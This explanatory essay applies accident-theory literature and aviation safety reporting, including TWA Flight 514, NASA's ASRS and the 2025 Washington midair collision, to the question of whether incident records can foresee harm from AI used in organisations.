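# Foreseeing the risks of AI used in organisations: what accident and incident records can and cannot show

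## Accidents with ordinary causes, and the records kept of them

Companies, hospitals and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) in work where a mistake can injure someone, halt a service or lose money. To judge the risk of such a use, an organisation would normally look at what went wrong before. Airlines and their regulators have decades of accident and incident reports to draw on. The reports on AI go back only a few years, and many describe systems that their makers have since replaced. Can people use such a short record to foresee harm from AI?

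Older industries offer some evidence, because their investigators have had time to learn what usually causes accidents. Many of these causes are ordinary. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, cites an analysis of 180 significant events that nuclear plants reported in 1983 and 1984. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to design. Deficient procedures or documentation made up the largest part of the human share, at 43%, or more than a fifth of all the causes. Operators started only about 8% of the total. Most of the rest came from maintenance or earlier management decisions.

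A badly written procedure is easy to correct once somebody points it out. But it is hard to spot before an accident among thousands of others that do no harm, and hard to trace afterwards because it did damage only in combination with other factors.

### Terms

In a hypothetical hotel, the cleaners work from a printed card that tells them to top up the descaling bucket from "the white bottle". The cupboard held only one white bottle when the housekeeper wrote the card, but the purchasing office later switched to a cheaper supplier whose bleach also comes in white bottles. A cleaner following the card could now add bleach to the acid descaler, which would give off chlorine gas.

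The two liquids, side by side in bottles that look alike, are a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm. The wording of the card is a *latent condition*, a weakness in design, management or regulation that goes unnoticed until other events expose it. One morning a cleaner picks up the bleach, smells it and puts it back. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A week later a colleague pours in a capful, coughs for an hour and carries on working. Both are *incidents*, events that caused harm or could have. Then a new cleaner pours in half a litre, in a bathroom with a broken fan, and goes to hospital with damaged lungs. This is an *accident*, an unintended event that causes serious harm. The two earlier events were its *precursors*, because they shared some of its causes.

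The cleaners, card, bottles, fan and purchasing office make up a *socio-technical system*, in which people, organisations, rules and machines work together and safety depends on how they interact. If the housekeeper noted the two earlier events in a logbook, that logbook is the hotel's *incident record*.

Definitions of "accident" and "incident" vary. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "accident" only for a failure that damages more than one unit and disrupts the output of the system, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) recount in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. He called damage to a part or a single unit an incident. Databases and laws differ in similar ways, so two counts of "AI incidents" may cover different kinds of events.

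### Why ordinary causes are hard to trace

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied disasters through the reports of public inquiries. In a 1976 article, quoted at length in the 2023 retrospective *Barry Turner*, he concluded that the three disasters he had examined had been incubating for years. During the incubation period, events accumulate that contradict what an organisation believes about its hazards, and people overlook or misread them. Some are busy with a "decoy" problem that hides a larger one, and some dismiss complaints from outsiders, such as a hotel guest who mentions a smell at the front desk. Rules go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Chris Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* repeats a summary of Turner that adds another obstacle, which is that the information may not fit the categories an organisation already uses. This seems especially likely with a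 new technology, because its users inherit reporting forms designed for an old one.

Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He argued that in systems with complex interactions, small failures can combine in ways that no designer anticipated. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that one process follows another with no slack or time to intervene, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Someone who had read past reports could have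 known about most of these failures and still not have expected the accident.

Reason's account puts more weight on managers and designers. He separated active failures, the errors of pilots or control-room staff that have an immediate effect, from latent failures, which may lie dormant for years. He compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in a body. An accident happens when several of them combine with a local trigger to get through every layer of defence. Each cause is necessary but not sufficient. Later writers call this the Swiss cheese model. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the triggers, but he believed that someone with access to the system and knowledge of it could assess the latent failures. He acknowledged that the pathogen comparison would be of no use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

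In the view of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion came from a steady drift in behaviour towards the limit of safety, under pressure to cut costs, rather than from coincidence. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for the least effort. In a system with several layers of defence, a breach of one layer has no visible effect, so nobody learns how near the limit is. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) uses the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable. Each decision was reasonable from the position of the person making it, but none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen concluded that if somebody had removed the "root cause", another cause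 would very likely have set off the accident at some other time.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can stop treating a recurring problem as a warning, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. They investigated and fixed the problem each time, and the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine relates in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* links this to the shuttle being an experimental craft, with anomalies on many parts on every mission, so that one more did not stand out. The same happened with the foam debris that preceded the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Similarly, in a hotel whose bathrooms always smell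 faintly of chemicals, it is hard to recognise a chemical smell as a warning.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that searching for the part that failed can be a mistake, because safety is a property of the whole system. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although nothing in it broke. As expected, its legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. Leveson and colleagues distinguish reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses. Reactors of the Chernobyl design were calculated to be highly reliable, with 10,000 years between failures. Like the lander's parts, the hotel's card, bottles and cleaner all met the requirements somebody had set for them.

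The choice among these accounts affects what later readers find on file. An investigator who looks for a broken part will record the fan, while one who thinks as Rasmussen did will ask about the purchasing budget. The 2025 article *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions built into an accident model shape how an investigation is carried out, and so what it finds.

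### Whether a careful organisation can avoid them

Perrow concluded that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are rare but inevitable, which is why he called them "normal". He argued that where a single accident could kill hundreds of people, society should redesign the system, shrink it or give it up. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others responded with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few serious failures. Their examples included American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to training, constant attention to small errors and a willingness to let expertise override rank. Reason describes how, when one controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues would gather silently, point to the danger spots and leave once the load eased.

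The two sides disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous design, and neither has a clean test. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons and, by Perrow's account, found the optimistic theory inadequate. But Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could show either how lucky the military had been or how well its defences worked.

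Leveson and her colleagues find faults in both Perrow's theory and the research on high-reliability organisations. Perrow's chart puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, although airliners rarely crash and no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Perrow conceded that he may have judged complexity and coupling partly by how often accidents happened, which would make his argument circular. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so they cannot show that the practices they observed produced those records. Leveson argues that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft.

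The value of backup parts is also disputed. They help when components fail at random and independently, but not when a single cause makes both the part and its spare fail. This happened with *Challenger*'s primary and secondary O-rings, and having the spare had encouraged NASA to launch.

For a new technology, the strongest objection is about how well organisations understand their work. La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations that knew almost everything technical about their work and whose processes had hardly changed for years. Few organisations that use AI fit either description, which weakens the case for expecting their staff to match the safety record of an aircraft carrier through diligence alone. But this doesn't make Perrow right about them, because coupling depends partly on design. A company can decide whether an AI system's output takes effect at once or waits for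 a person to check it.

### Counting, explaining and warning

People ask a record to do three different jobs, and a record that serves for one may be useless for another.

Anyone estimating how often something happens needs the number of events and the *exposure*, the amount of use over which they occurred. Two wrong pours in a logbook are a much higher rate if the cleaners filled 500 buckets than if they filled 50,000. It also matters which events are counted. Perrow notes that hundreds of chemical plants with the potential for a disaster like Bhopal operated for decades, and there was one Bhopal. Yet the US government calculated that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, which were not disasters because the wind, the hour or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. Counting only disasters would have made the risk in the United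 States seem close to nil. Counts can also leave out the people most at risk. In the American petrochemical industry, contractors did the most dangerous work, but their deaths were included in another industry's statistics.

Explaining an accident requires detail about the event and information about similar cases where no accident happened, which few records contain. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had both but no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference. Still, even a single case can reveal a good deal, and a volume on medical error from the National Academies Press describes accidents as "a form of information about a system."

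Accident records are hardest to use for warning, because the reader has to recognise in old events something that has not happened yet, and needs the authority to act on it. Reason considered accident reports on their own "too little and too late" for this purpose because they arrive after the event. Leveson similarly criticises the habit of flying, crashing, fixing and flying again because, as *System safety engineering*, a summary of her 2012 book, explains, one accident is already too many with some technologies. Extrapolating from limited records does not solve the problem. Perrow cites the sociologist Lee Clarke's work on "fantasy documents", which are plans for events beyond anyone's experience, such as the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor meltdown. Organisations based these plans on unrealistic assumptions and on extrapolation from minor incidents.

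Some of what a record contains may apply to new settings better than the rest. Reason distinguished types of failure from tokens. Poor training is a type, and the particular blunders it leads to are tokens, most of them unforeseeable and a few bizarre. A hospital that installs an AI system has no record of tokens for it, but may well have a record of types, such as ambiguous instructions, checks that everybody assumes someone else performs, and rules written for older equipment. Carl Macrae's SOTEC framework is an attempt to organise such types by structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk. A list of types may not be specific enough to act on, however. Advice to check for ambiguous instructions would have been sound for the hotel, but hard to follow because it had hundreds of instructions.

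### What anyone could have foreseen

Some harms come from a risk that was on record and that nobody acted on. The *Challenger* accident is partly such a case, because NASA had documented and discussed earlier damage to the O-rings. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) attributes missed warnings to blind spots in what people know, to denial of risk and to structural impediments. When the warning is already on file, denial and structural impediments seem the most likely causes, and more data do little good if the people who hold them cannot or will not act. But the engineers who warned about the cold before the *Challenger* launch lacked the data to persuade their managers, so a fuller record of how cold affected the O-rings might have changed the decision.

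Other dangers can be worked out in advance even though no record shows them. The Mars Polar Lander could have been saved without an earlier crash to learn from. One group of people could have known that the legs produced spurious signals, and another knew that the software would treat a signal as a landing, but someone had to put the two facts together. A structured search for dangers of this kind is called hazard analysis. In the hotel, it might have meant taking the card to the cupboard on the day the new bottles came and checking it against them.

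The remaining harms are those that nobody could reasonably have foreseen with the knowledge of the time. Clear examples are hard to find. Perrow would cite Three Mile Island, because the designers had not conceived of how steam could mislead the operators. A critic can reply that three of the four failures had happened before and were on record, so the risk was foreseeable. When a harm is unforeseeable, a longer record of other events would not have helped, and protection has to come from measures that limit the damage, such as slack in the process, a way to stop it, and distance from bystanders.

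Everyone who sorts accidents in this way already knows the outcome, which can bias their judgement. In experiments reported in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), people who were told how an episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who were not told. They also changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Both effects occurred even when the reported ending was false. After an accident, the two relevant entries in a log of a thousand seem to stand out. An unforeseeable accident can thus look like one that was on record, or that a competent analyst would have caught.

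*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found that the effect was small on average, with a correlation of 0.17, and varied with people's familiarity with the task. An effect this small does not excuse every organisation that claims it could not have foreseen an accident. But the average comes from judgements of probability, and does not measure how knowing about an accident also affects which documents an inquiry selects. Turner recognised this problem and cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in light of what happened later.

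Federal safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe. Shortly afterwards it released toxic gas, and about 100 people needed hospital treatment. The inspectors returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Perrow tells the story as an example of retrospective judgement, but a careless first inspection could also explain it. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need the notes from the first visit, written before the leak, and the notes on plants that passed the same inspection and never leaked.

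## TWA Flight 514 and the start of confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 flew into a mountainside in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots and the air traffic controller had understood the same routine phrase differently. Several organisations had described that ambiguity in writing before the crash, and their notes survive.

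### A clearance with two meanings

Flight 514 was on its way from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds stopped landings there, and the captain diverted to Dulles. In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the cockpit recordings to reconstruct what followed. About 80 nautical miles out, a controller directed the aircraft onto a line leading straight to the radio beacon at Dulles. Only the part of that line closer to the airport belonged to the published approach to runway 12, and pilots had no clearly defined minimum altitude for the part further out.

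At 11:04 the crew reported that they were level at 7,000 feet. Five seconds later, when they were still 44 nautical miles from the airport, the approach controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the first officer, who was flying, began descending at once.

The 1,800-foot figure came from the approach chart, where it was the correct minimum for the last part of the approach, beyond a point called Round Hill. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on a neighbouring route to Round Hill and marked an obstacle 1,764 feet high near where the aircraft crashed. Its side view of the descent covered only the last six miles and began at 1,800 feet. No rule required the two views to cover the same distance, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration, which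 regulates American aviation and employs its air traffic controllers.

Three minutes into the descent, the captain noticed the discrepancy and said, "According to this dumb sheet it says thirty-four hundred to Round Hill." The first officer began to object, but the captain answered that a clearance meant they could go down to the initial approach altitude, and the crew carried on. In cloud and turbulence, the aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet. A warning horn sounded seven seconds before it struck the western slope of Mount Weather at about 1,675 feet, 25 nautical miles from Dulles. Rain echoes had obscured the flight's altitude on the controller's radar screen, and he did not see it and call the crew until half a minute after the crash had killed them.

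The controller believed that the pilots were responsible for staying clear of the ground. FAA rules required him to give altitude limits to a "radar arrival", but he and his colleagues did not count Flight 514 as one because its pilots were doing their own navigation, using a radio beacon. The pilots knew they were on radar and believed that no controller would clear them for an approach until they were past all the high ground.

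Both beliefs had a history. As radar improved, controllers had begun to send aircraft off the published routes and below the altitudes on the charts, using a set of safe minimum altitudes that pilots could not see. Pilots got used to this and often did not know exactly where they were in relation to the terrain. The NTSB found that the rules did not define "radar arrival", and that responsibility for avoiding the ground could pass from controller to pilot without anyone telling the pilot. An old instruction in the FAA's manual for pilots, to begin descending to the "approach" altitude as soon as possible after a clearance, may have added to the confusion. The FAA deleted it in May 1970 without the usual mark to show a change, and some pilots never noticed.

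The board split three to two on the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, which they traced to unclear procedures, and listed the FAA's inaction as a contributing factor. The two dissenting members saw no problem with the terminology. They thought the controller had failed to apply an existing rule, and the pilot had failed to follow the chart or ask a question. But they conceded that other controllers at Dulles, judging by their testimony, would have handled the flight in much the same way. If so, replacing one controller would not have removed the hazard.

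Half an hour before the crash, another airline captain had received the same clearance, also far from the airport and without an altitude. He asked the controller for the minimum altitude at his position, accepted an offer of radar guidance and landed normally. Asking one question had been enough to avoid the danger. Perrow found that most investigations lacked this kind of comparison.

### Warnings already on file

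In 1967 the US Air Force questioned the FAA's rules on who was responsible for keeping aircraft clear of terrain, and the two organisations were still exchanging letters when Flight 514 crashed. TWA wrote to the FAA on 1 July 1970, warning that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, and that December it sent its controllers a notice acknowledging "some pilot and controller misunderstanding", but it cancelled the notice six months later. At the public hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding, a claim the board rejected.

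The closest warning came six weeks before the accident. The NTSB did not name the airline, but it was United, according to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was set up later. A United crew approaching Dulles at night received a clearance for the same approach, and the captain believed he could descend immediately. He looked at the side view on the chart, missed the higher minimum altitude on the other drawing, and was at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out. He landed safely, and the crew found the mistake when they reviewed the chart on the ground. There was rock at about 1,675 feet on that line, so the flight may have avoided the same accident by roughly 100 feet.

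The crew reported it because United had started an anonymous reporting programme in January 1974 and promised not to punish anyone for what they disclosed. The airline investigated and contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles. Its representative understood that controllers would in future issue the clearance closer to the airport, at about 30 miles, and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and concluded that it did not need to make recommendations to the FAA. This was a weak test, because a pilot studying a chart at a desk has not just heard a controller clear him for the approach. The airline did send a notice to its own crews: "The words 'cleared for approach' generally put the flightcrew on their own."

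TWA's pilots never saw the notice, because airlines had no channel for passing such warnings to one another. The FAA also had no formal system for reports about confusing procedures, and witnesses at the hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet for fear of punishment. Accounts differ on how much the FAA heard. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes NASA's Linda Connell as recalling that United had told the FAA about the confusion and that the agency "didn't know what to do with the information". The NTSB mentions only the contact with the tower.

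United's notice would probably have helped the captain of Flight 514. He had seen the figure of 3,400 feet but dismissed it because he believed that a clearance overrode it, and the notice corrected that belief. More reports of the same kind would have added little, because TWA's management and the FAA had already known of the ambiguity for four years. The organisations that held the warnings either did not act on them or did not pass them on to the pilots who needed them.

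### A reporting system outside the regulator

The FAA opened a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA, it had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports, because it also fined pilots and suspended their licences. The union suggested NASA instead, and NASA's system began work on 15 April 1976. The NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the four principles on which researchers designed the system: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the organisation that runs it is independent. The FAA pays for the system but does not operate it.

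NASA's independence from the FAA addresses pilots' fear of handing evidence to an enforcer. The FAA may still learn of a mistake in other ways, such as from radar, so pilots also get limited immunity. According to the NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days will not be fined or suspended, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. In effect, the FAA gives up some penalties in exchange for information it would not otherwise get.

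NASA also removes names. It cuts off the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it to them as proof of filing. Once the analysis is complete, it destroys the original report. NASA may not tell the FAA who filed a report, and the FAA may not ask. NASA removes airlines' names as well. The sociologist Tamuz (2004) points out in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that this prevents anyone from using the reports to find out that a particular airline has a problem. But pilots from rival airlines are willing to contribute to a common pool, where analysts can recognise a rare pattern that each airline would take for a one-off. Airlines' internal programmes are less able to reveal such patterns, but their staff can investigate a report and change a procedure themselves.

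Two analysts read each report within five working days. Many of the analysts are retired pilots and controllers, and they may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. They judge an event by what could have happened as well as by what did, which takes experience. An uneventful landing at Dulles in October 1974 would have looked harmless to someone without aviation experience. After an accident, analysts search the database for similar events. Fewer than 20% of reports go into that database in full, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

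If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023 an alert about confusing markings led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted cross. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts in 50 years, but it cannot make anyone respond. Tamuz describes how analysts noticed that experienced pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right people at the FAA, and nothing changed until several accidents had occurred. The NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) quotes a controller who described a jet and a small aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro airport, outside New York, and added, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." The same failure to act on recorded hazards occurred on a larger scale before the 2025 midair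 collision at Washington, which followed thousands of near misses.

### The size of the record and its biases

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992. The total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots filed nearly half of the June reports, and controllers filed fewer than 4%. NASA issued 35 alerts that month.

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many people choose to report, so it cannot measure danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this drop is not evidence that each flight became safer. Smaller changes are just as hard to interpret. The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported that reports of rule violations to a programme for charter operators fell from six in January 2025 to none in June. The programme's managers offered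 several possible explanations, including better compliance and the time of year, but also warned that pilots might have stopped taking part.

Immunity affects who reports and what they say. Tamuz found that some pilots send only a few lines about a missed altitude, apparently just to protect themselves. Others describe in detail how a violation could have ended in a crash, and some report dangers even though they have broken no rule and gain nothing. NASA does not verify any of these accounts. People also cannot report what they did not notice. In an LSE review of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book on airline safety investigators, John Downer gives the example of a controller who almost confuses two call signs and may come close to a disaster without knowing it.

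The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concluded that voluntary reports cannot yield statistically valid measures of safety. It added that nobody had shown that changes in the rate of incidents, or even of non-fatal accidents, predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. This is a serious objection to using incident counts as a forecast, but it has less force against reading the reports one by one. A single account from United's crew was enough to show the danger without any rate, because it identified the airport, the runway, the phrase and the false belief.

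### Investigators, recorders and warning devices

Confidential reporting is one part of a larger system that includes accident investigation. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB is separate from the FAA and can criticise it, as it did in 1975, but can only recommend changes. In practice, stating a cause is close to assigning blame. According to the FAA's summary of the crash, the board placed "primary responsibility" on the pilots.

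Investigators also have to reconstruct events from wreckage. According to the NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, crew members are often dead, and survivors may have strong reasons not to admit a mistake. Flight recorders supply some of the missing information. Without the cockpit recording from Flight 514, nobody would have known that the captain saw the safe altitude, or why he dismissed it.

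Since the 1990s airlines have also collected recorder data from ordinary flights and searched them for events such as unusually steep descents. This covers every flight by a suitably equipped aircraft, whether or not the crew noticed or reported anything, so airlines can calculate how often an event occurs per flight, which they cannot do from voluntary reports alone. But the data do not show what the pilots intended. For Flight 514, they would have shown only a smooth descent to an altitude that the crew had chosen.

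It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record comes from reporting. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. After the same crash, the FAA also required controllers to give altitude limits with such clearances and ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots of approaching ground. The FAA considers the device the most important result of the accident. Together with a later version, it helped cut crashes of this type from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The device works whatever the reason for the descent, even if no one has ever reported that reason.

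### Which accidents airlines learn from

All American airlines work under the same regulator and can read the same accident reports, yet their safety records have differed. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) asked whether the kind of accident an airline had suffered affected its later safety record. They studied the accidents and incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 and measured learning as a fall in an airline's later accident and incident rates, after allowing for other influences. The nine largest airlines had events to learn from, averaging 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996.

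Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose past errors had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Some accidents have a single cause, as when a Delta flight attendant was badly hurt in turbulence in 1995 because of not sitting down when told to. Others have several causes. After birds entered an engine of a Southwest aircraft, the pilot wrongly abandoned the take-off, and an attendant ordered an evacuation without locating the suspected fire or telling the captain or colleagues. The airline had also not trained all its crews to work together.

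They suggest that variety makes it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. An executive told them about an airline that had two apparently unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers, and the engines lost their oil. Managers saw only when they considered the two accidents together that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying, in a company that prized punctual departures.

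The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines, which have a narrow range of operations. Generalists, with a wider range, learned instead from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology. The authors' explanation is that simple organisations can use complicated information, while complex ones do better when the information is simple. The study is observational, and airlines with varied accidents may differ from their rivals in ways the controls did not capture. If the finding is right, large organisations with many kinds of work depend most on hearing about others' mistakes, which the airlines could not do in 1974.

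### Copying aviation for AI

NASA now runs a similar system for American railways, and its history lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have followed the model. Connell argued for adopting it in other industries in the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The model's spread does not show that it works in other fields, however, and hospitals that copied aviation have had trouble getting staff to report AI failures. Several conditions that helped the airlines are missing or weaker in organisations that use AI.

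Aviation has few manufacturers, so a fault found on one Boeing 727 mattered to everyone who flew the type. AI is similar in that many companies build on models from a handful of suppliers. But each company adds its own instructions, data and permissions, and harm often depends on how these combine with the model, so a report from one company may be of little use to another. Advocates of the comparison can answer that a fault in the model itself would affect every company using it, and that a supplier can correct software for all its customers much faster than an airport can repaint its taxiways.

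The lack of common procedures is a clearer difference between AI and aviation. Pilots and controllers at every American airport used the phrase "cleared for the approach", so one rule change could protect them all. A bank and a hospital that use the same AI model have no such common procedures. In 1974, however, pilots and controllers still worked from separate manuals and gave different meanings to basic terms, and the NTSB had to recommend a common glossary. Supporters of an AI reporting system could fairly argue that reporting and investigation may produce a shared language, which need not exist beforehand.

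The lack of trained reporters looks harder to overcome. Pilots learn about NASA's forms during their training, know what a normal flight is like, and may die if they ignore a danger. An office worker who receives a plausible but false answer from an AI system may never find out, and the harm may fall on a customer. Immunity would also help this worker less. The FAA can offer it by waiving a penalty, but most people who use AI at work hold no licence that a regulator could suspend. They are more likely to fear their employer, and their employer is more likely to fear a lawsuit. One reply is that companies can promise immunity themselves, as United did before any national system existed. Another is that automatic logs could do for AI what flight-data monitoring does for airlines. The logs would have the same limitation as flight data, because they would record what a system did but not how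 its users interpreted it.

Aviation changes slowly. Airliners stay in service for decades, and a warning the Air Force gave in 1967 still applied seven years later. AI suppliers replace their models within months, so a report about one version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. This is a strong reason not to use old AI incidents to estimate how often a current system will fail.

Changes to an AI model matter less where the weakness lies in how work is divided between people and machines. Flight 514 had this kind of weakness, because the pilots and controllers each thought the other was responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of the ground. A company that introduces an AI system to check documents can create the same gap if its staff assume the system has checked a figure and the supplier assumes the staff will check it. Replacing the model would not close that gap, so a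 report about it could still be useful to another company several versions later.

Someone would have to collect such reports. The FAA's first programme failed because the people with the information did not trust the FAA with it. AI suppliers and regulators would face a similar problem if they collected the reports themselves, because suppliers have products to sell and regulators can impose penalties.

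## The 2025 midair collision at Washington: thousands of near misses on file

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where TWA Flight 514 had been due to land in 1974. All 64 people on the airliner and the three in the helicopter died. Investigators of the 1974 crash had found a few warnings in letters and in one airline's files, but this time they found records of thousands of encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport, most of them in FAA systems.

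### How the two aircraft met

The helicopter, a Black Hawk, was on a flight to test its pilot's skills with night-vision goggles. It was heading south on Route 4, a published helicopter path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The airliner, a regional jet from Wichita, was coming from the south to land on runway 1. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which took the jet across Route 4. Controllers there often made this request to make room for takeoffs between landings.

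Within six weeks of the accident, the NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet descending normally to runway 33. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The FAA had not designed the helicopter routes to keep the two kinds of traffic apart, but its chart carried no warning of this, and several Army pilots assumed that staying below 200 feet kept them clear of airliners. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low because of several small errors, each within the permitted tolerance.

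The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the controller was doing two jobs, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the jobs between two people. Ten to 15 minutes before the accident he had felt "a little overwhelmed", but his workload eased when a helicopter left his area, and he did not ask for help. Traffic then increased again. In the last two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio messages, and at one point he was responsible for 12 aircraft.

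The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet two minutes before the collision and said that it was circling to runway 33. Poor reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for seeing the other aircraft and staying clear of it. The controller agreed. But five airliners were approaching from the south, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a cluster of lights. The NTSB concluded that the instructor was probably looking at the wrong airliner.

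About 20 seconds before the collision, after an alarm sounded in the tower, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight. The jet's pilots could not hear him because helicopters and aeroplanes used separate frequencies. The controller had not told them about the helicopter, and they noticed it about one second before impact.

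Almost everything in this sequence was routine at Washington. Controllers regularly combined the two jobs and relied on visual separation whenever the weather allowed. Without it, they would have had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, by holding helicopters and sometimes telling airliners to abandon a landing. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, used Vaughan's term for such habits, the normalisation of deviance.

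The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the helicopter route first in its statement of probable cause, followed by the FAA's failure to review routes and data and to act on recommendations. The statement also lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors.

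### What was on file

The evidence of earlier encounters came from pilots and controllers, who had reported events that worried them, and from radar, which had tracked aircraft whether or not anyone was worried. The table uses the NTSB's figures. In the "shared programme", the FAA and more than 250 airlines and other organisations pool safety data.

| Source | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Who could read it |
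|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, shared programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls | January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA, shared programme |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA, shared programme |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 33 close calls | 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
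| Army near-miss reports | None | October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |
| Radar data, first set | 15,214 within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, including 85 within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | Mainly the FAA and shared programme |
| Radar data, second set | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |

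The number 85 appears twice by coincidence, once for pilots' reports and once for very close encounters on radar. The rows also overlap, since a pilot and a controller may have reported the same event, so their sum would be meaningless.

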